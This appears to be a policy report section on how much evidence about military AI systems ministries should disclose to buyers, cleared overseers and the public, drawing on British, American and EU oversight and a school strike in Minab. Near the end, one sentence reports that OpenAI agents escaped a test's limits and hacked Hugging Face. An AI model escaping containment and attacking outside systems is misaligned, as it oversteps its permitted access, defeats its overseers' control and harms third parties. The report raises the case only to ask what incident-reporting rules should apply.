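The ministry's buyers need almost all the information about the tool, because they have to decide whether a particular version is good enough for a particular use. This includes the failure rates for each kind of weather, the names of the upstream suppliers and the full contract.

Cleared overseers, such as auditors and the members of some parliamentary committees, are people outside the ministry who may read secret documents. They have to find out whether the buyers followed the rules and whether the evidence justified the approval, but they don't have to repeat the tests. They need to pick the systems they review, because a ministry would probably show them its best work, and they need the complete file on each one. They also need the right to question the testers and to publish a conclusion.

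Voters, journalists and researchers need to know what the armed forces use AI for, which rules apply, how much it costs, and what has gone wrong. Voters do not need to know how well a tool works in haze to decide whether software should help choose targets.

Britain's Defence Committee has the most relevant remit for overseeing military AI, but its access to secrets is the weakest of the bodies described here. Its *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* describes the committee's job as examining the Ministry of Defence's "expenditure, administration, and policy", which covers every purchase of AI. The committee has no legal right to classified documents and depends on the ministry for briefings. The Intelligence and Security Committee has legal powers to obtain secret material, but it deals mainly with the intelligence agencies, and the prime minister can remove passages from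 its reports. The National Audit Office can demand the ministry's documents, but it examines whether officials spent money well and may not question the policy.

### The arguments for secrecy and for disclosure

The argument for keeping assurance evidence secret has three premises:

1. An enemy can exploit a weakness that a ministry publishes.
2. Suppliers will hand over less evidence if it might leak.
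3. Allies share their findings only in confidence.

People who want more disclosure argue that taxpayers should know what they are buying, that a government should not be the only judge of whether its own conduct is lawful, and that outsiders find mistakes that insiders miss or choose not to report. In *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment*, Afina (2023) accepts that defence technology companies have to be opaque, but warns that too much secrecy puts them beyond democratic control.

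The first premise is true of some information and false of other information. For the drone-video tool, a ministry might divide the evidence like this:

| Information | Buyers | Cleared overseers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | Every rate, by version and conditions | The same, for systems they choose | Whether the tool met its pass mark; how many alarms are false |
| Suppliers | The full bill of materials | The same, and which systems share a foundation model | The integrator, the foundation model's developer and the price |
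| Test method | Everything, including the test video | Everything | Measures, sample sizes and pass marks |
| Incidents | All logs | The full inquiry | What happened, why, and what the ministry changed |
| Usage terms | The whole contract | The whole contract | Permitted and forbidden uses |

The ministry has good reason to hide that the tool misses 43 of every 100 vehicles in haze. It missed only 7 in 100 across the whole test, so an enemy who knew of the weakness and moved only in haze could get about six times as many vehicles past it. But if the ministry publishes only the overall detection rate of 93 per cent, the public will overestimate the tool. Someone who has seen both figures therefore has to confirm that the published one is fair. The ministry can publish the details once the integrator has fixed the fault and no ally still uses the old version. The false-alarm rate is less useful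 to an enemy and matters more to civilians, who are in danger if the tool mistakes their lorry for a missile launcher.

Publishing the names of suppliers carries some risk, because a spy who wants to plant pictures in the training data first has to find out who sells that data. The integrator's name is less sensitive, since the company probably advertises its defence work. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the UN convention against corruption requires states to base procurement on transparency and competition, which is a legal reason to publish such information. Overseers also need the names of upstream suppliers, because five products from five suppliers may look like healthy competition but could all fail on the same day if they contain the same foundation model.

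An enemy learns almost nothing from a test method. If the ministry discloses that it flew the tool 299 times without a freeze, a statistician can ask whether all the flights were in one cool week. Cryptographers have long worked this way, publishing their designs and hiding only the keys. The US government chose its current encryption standard in an open competition and in 2003 approved it for top-secret information. The comparison has limits, because a soldier can replace a stolen key in seconds, but a weakness in a model lasts until somebody retrains it. The ministry should also hide the test video, which suppliers could train on, and the list of camouflage patterns its testers tried, which would reveal the ones they didn't try.

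### A strike and a secret inquiry

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against military drones and AI targeting. The Pentagon announced an inquiry in March but had published no report more than six months later.

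Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg News. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards site, and a wall had separated the two for at least nine years. The officials said staff had to reassess more than a thousand possible targets within days, work that took weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, Palantir's targeting system, and expected it to flag outdated intelligence.

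Iran knew at once what the missiles had hit, so the secrecy kept the cause from everyone else. NATO and other users of Palantir's software needed the warning about out-of-date intelligence, which contains no details of a sensor or a weapon. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. The full inquiry probably contains details worth protecting, such as how the military compiles its target lists, but the Pentagon could remove those. An official account would also help to settle how far the software contributed to the mistake, which is still disputed.

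### Secret law and late disclosure

An enemy gains little from learning that a supplier forbids the surveillance of its own country's citizens. The exit terms are more sensitive, because a hostile government would benefit from knowing that a supplier can leave after 90 days when a replacement takes 14 months. A ministry could publish the permitted and forbidden uses and withhold the rest. It should also publish how its lawyers interpret those terms, since a phrase such as "all lawful uses" means little to a reader who doesn't know what the government considers lawful.

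Oversight by people with security clearances cannot fully make up for secrecy about how the government interprets the law. For years, members of the US Senate's intelligence committee knew that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under a secret interpretation of a surveillance law. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned in 2011 that the public would be shocked, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining why. Edward Snowden leaked the details in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

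A British case shows how secrecy can shut out even cleared overseers. In 2022 a defence official accidentally leaked the details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. From September 2023 to July 2025, a court order banned anyone from reporting the leak or the order itself. The government did not tell the Intelligence and Security Committee about the leak either. A review the ministry commissioned later concluded that the leak had probably not added much to the danger the Afghans already faced, although lives had at first seemed to depend on the order. Ministries should therefore give every secret a date on which someone outside the project must decide whether to keep it.

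### Suppliers and allies

The second premise, about suppliers, holds for evidence they volunteer, because a company that expects bad headlines has a reason not to look for faults. It is weaker for evidence that a contract requires or that the ministry's own testers produce. Huawei kept opening its code to the Banbury centre for years while the oversight board published severe criticism of the company's engineering. Trade secrets do need protection, but publishing a model's error rate would not let a competitor copy the model.

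A ministry that published an ally's findings without permission would soon stop receiving them. But the country that produced the information usually decides who else may see it, and this can exclude the buyer's own parliament. If British officials approve an American tool because of a secret American test, a British auditor may need American permission to read the results. The problem grows as ministries rely more on each other's evidence. Allies could avoid it by agreeing in advance that each country's overseers with security clearance may read any allied evidence their own ministry relied on.

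### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a legal review when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. Reviewers ask, for example, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target and whether it causes needless suffering. Because the duty covers acquisition, a ministry that buys from an ally must reach its own conclusion.

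The protocol binds more than 170 states, including every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. Israel and India have not joined either. The United States has nonetheless reviewed new weapons under its own rules since 1974.

Goussac and Boulanin explain that the protocol does not define "new" or "weapons, means and methods of warfare". A tool that finds video clips for instructors is clearly not a weapon, while a version that sends targets to the artillery probably needs a review. It is less clear whether a tool that drafts reports for an officer who may then order a strike needs one.

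Updates make this harder. If the integrator retrains the artillery version every three months, it will produce twelve more versions in three years. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews covers existing weapons if a state's modifications alter their function. A new warhead on a missile is usually visible, but retraining can change which lorries the tool mistakes for tanks without changing its stated function.

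Lawyers could deal with this by stating the conditions on which their conclusion depends. They might approve the artillery link on condition that a person confirms every mark and that the tool wrongly marks no more than 0.2 per cent of other objects. Testers would check every update against these conditions and return it to the lawyers if it failed. Goussac and Boulanin suggest that contracts provide for repeated assessments and require suppliers to share the necessary documents. Members of the British Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel wanted future AI toolkits to include guidance on Article 36 (*MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2024).

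Governments publish very little about these reviews, and the protocol does not require them to. Britain has described its procedure but does not publish the results. In Ukraine, products that the state funds or markets through its defence technology platform, Brave1, reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but Goussac and Boulanin found few details of how it works. They also found that public American documents do not explain how a thorough review can fit into a much shorter purchasing schedule.

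A review may describe a weapon's limits, so a government can reasonably keep the full text secret. It could still publish the review's date and the software version and uses it covered. Parliament would then know if the armed forces had connected a tool to the artillery based on a review that covered only video analysis.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and requires testing, records and human oversight for others it classes as high-risk. It does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by companies or ministries. The Act's preamble explains that national security is the responsibility of each member state, and that international law is a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

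The Act does not apply to the drone-video tool if the integrator sells it exclusively to armies. If the integrator also sells the tool to police forces, the integrator has to follow any rules the Act sets for that civilian use, although an army can still use the tool outside the Act. If an army lends its copy to the police to search for a suspect, whoever uses it for policing has to make sure that it complies.

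Ministries can benefit indirectly from the civilian rules. Since August 2025, companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market have had to prepare documentation for firms that build on those models and publish a summary of the training data. These rules probably cover the drone-video tool's foundation model, so the integrator should already have some of the documents the ministry wants. However, the Act gives no regulator the power to inspect a purely military system and does not require anyone to report an accident involving one. Each member state has to decide whether to fill this gap with its own law.

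### What Britain publishes

Britain publishes its main rules for military AI, in Part 1 of JSP 936, but hardly anything about how individual systems perform against them. Part 2, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not currently available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies training cards the Ministry of Defence helped to create. The page advises readers to ask their contact in the ministry. *The UK's AI Principles*, from the same website, describes a library of earlier ethical assessments, including the concerns they raised and the remedies that teams chose. The library may not be open to the public either.

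Secrecy may be justified for the library, which deals with real projects. The danger of publishing Part 2 is less clear, since it includes a primer of five questions for teams starting to think about ethics. A start-up without a contact in the ministry can't read guidance that is available to its established competitors.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 report on responsible AI gives the fullest public account of how 17 defence organisations apply the rules. Each organisation has a senior officer who submits a yearly statement based on "auditable evidence". The ministry published an 11-page summary of the statements, which openly reports shortages of skilled staff and inconsistent contracts. But the summary identifies no AI systems or incidents and gives no failure rates. In it, the ministry concludes that governance matches the level of AI activity, without giving figures for either, and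 promises action on "the report's recommendations" without listing them. The officers are also reporting on their own organisations. An auditor could learn much more by requesting the 17 statements and checking the evidence behind a few of them.

Since 2021, the Ministry of Defence has also had an ethics panel of academics, company experts and at least one campaigner. The panel is purely advisory, as the ministry explains on its website. One member, the Oxford professor Mariarosaria Taddeo, told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that the panel had so far only commented on drafts and that "more should be done", according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee*. The ministry says the panel later reviewed real cases too.

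The panel's published minutes are more revealing than the officers' report because they record disagreement. In May 2024 officials asked how to buy AI quickly for urgent operations, and the panel heard that it would be "questionable" to trade reliability for speed. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that the panel did not meet between February and December 2025, a period in which the government published a major defence review. At the December meeting, which lasted 90 minutes, members asked to meet more often. Drone Wars UK reports that the ministry has since replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", though the ministry's website still listed the panel in August 2026. If the new group does not publish minutes, outsiders will lose one of their few ways to follow these discussions.

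Parliament has mostly asked whether Britain is moving fast enough. The Defence Committee's 2025 inquiry found that Britain's defence AI sector was underdeveloped and needed better infrastructure, data and skills, according to Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield*. These findings are useful but don't show whether a particular system works. A House of Lords committee called for proper democratic oversight of AI weapons, and the government replied that its approach was already cautious, Computer Weekly reported.

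Ministers' answers add little. In October 2025 an MP asked what assessment the ministry had made of the merits of requiring transparency, testing and accountability in private contracts for AI. Pollard replied a week later without giving an assessment. He said that bought systems are held to the same standards as the ministry's own under JSP 936, and that the ministry would look to use independent assurance firms.

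Anyone can also request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and can appeal to the Information Commissioner if the ministry refuses. But a request can't produce records that don't exist. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the response to one request showed that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This concerns office work, not weapons, but without central records a committee would struggle to establish how often such information was wrong.

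Drone Wars UK has published what it believes is the first list of British military AI programmes. The Ministry of Defence refused to give details of three of the 26, the air force's Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. If campaigners can briefly describe the other 23, the ministry could safely publish such a list itself and leave out those that really are sensitive. The group also reports that a new £100 million taskforce for military AI has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. Exemptions may be justified when a project is urgent, but they make a later audit more important.

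Good spending records would also help. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), a House of Commons report on digital government as a whole, found that poor data on digital spending prevents the government from holding those responsible to account. It also found the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large providers, such as Palantir and Microsoft.

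### What comes out in the United States

Americans can learn more about particular systems and contracts than the British can, although often against the Pentagon's wishes. The department publishes its directive on autonomous weapons. Congress's auditors publish detailed criticism, including the number of empty posts in the office responsible for safe AI. The lawsuits over Anthropic revealed the company's usage restrictions and the department's reasons for objecting to them. The Intercept obtained contracts by suing for them, and officials leaked details of the Minab inquiry.

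Audits, court cases and journalism work because they don't depend on the Pentagon's goodwill, but they are slow and leave gaps. Lawsuits, for example, reveal contracts only when the two sides are in dispute. Toh and Mullins also point out that the military has little ability to oversee the models and data it uses, because it mostly rents commercial AI. Congress cannot get training records from the Pentagon if the developer never handed them over.

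### Publishing more without helping an enemy

States could publish what they expect from suppliers, as Goussac and Boulanin propose, without giving an enemy much help. For example, a published requirement that a tool identify at least 90 vehicles in 100 does not disclose how well the tool actually performs or where it fails. Some requirements, such as a height limit for a new drone, do reveal plans, but the ministry can put those in a classified annex for bidders. It can publish the rest without waiting for a new law. Bidders would then help enforce the standards, because a company that met them and lost to one that didn't would have grounds to complain. But the public would still not know whether the systems in service meet the standards.

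Ministries could publish summaries of classified tests. A summary might include the system's name and use, who tested it and how often, and whether it met the published minimum. Britain's reports on Huawei and the American testing office's unclassified annual reports are precedents. A ministry might write a flattering summary, so an auditor who has read the secret version should confirm that the public one is fair. The National Audit Office could do this in Britain if it had enough technical staff. Parliament would have to make publication a legal duty, because a ministry can easily abandon a voluntary practice. Even in the United States, where the testing office must report to Congress every year, the office's old reports disappeared from its website.

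Confidential incident reporting would help people admit mistakes that never become public. In Britain, civilian and military pilots report near-collisions to a joint board, which publishes its findings without naming the pilots. A similar body for military AI could collect reports from soldiers and suppliers, warn every user of the same model, and publish the lessons once a year. It should be independent of the commanders and project teams whose mistakes it hears about. The ministry can order its own staff to report and write the same duty into contracts. The Senate bill of October 2026 would add reporting duties for suppliers to American regulations.

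Reporting rules are unsettled for civilian AI as well. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. On 4 September the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the British minister for AI, asking what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

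Confidentiality should not cover cases where civilians die. Britain already publishes redacted inquiries into fatal military accidents, and it could do the same when an AI system may have contributed to a wrongful strike. A law could give the Ministry of Defence twelve months to publish the findings or explain the delay to a committee with security clearance. The committee would need the power to see the evidence and to tell the public if it found the explanation unconvincing.
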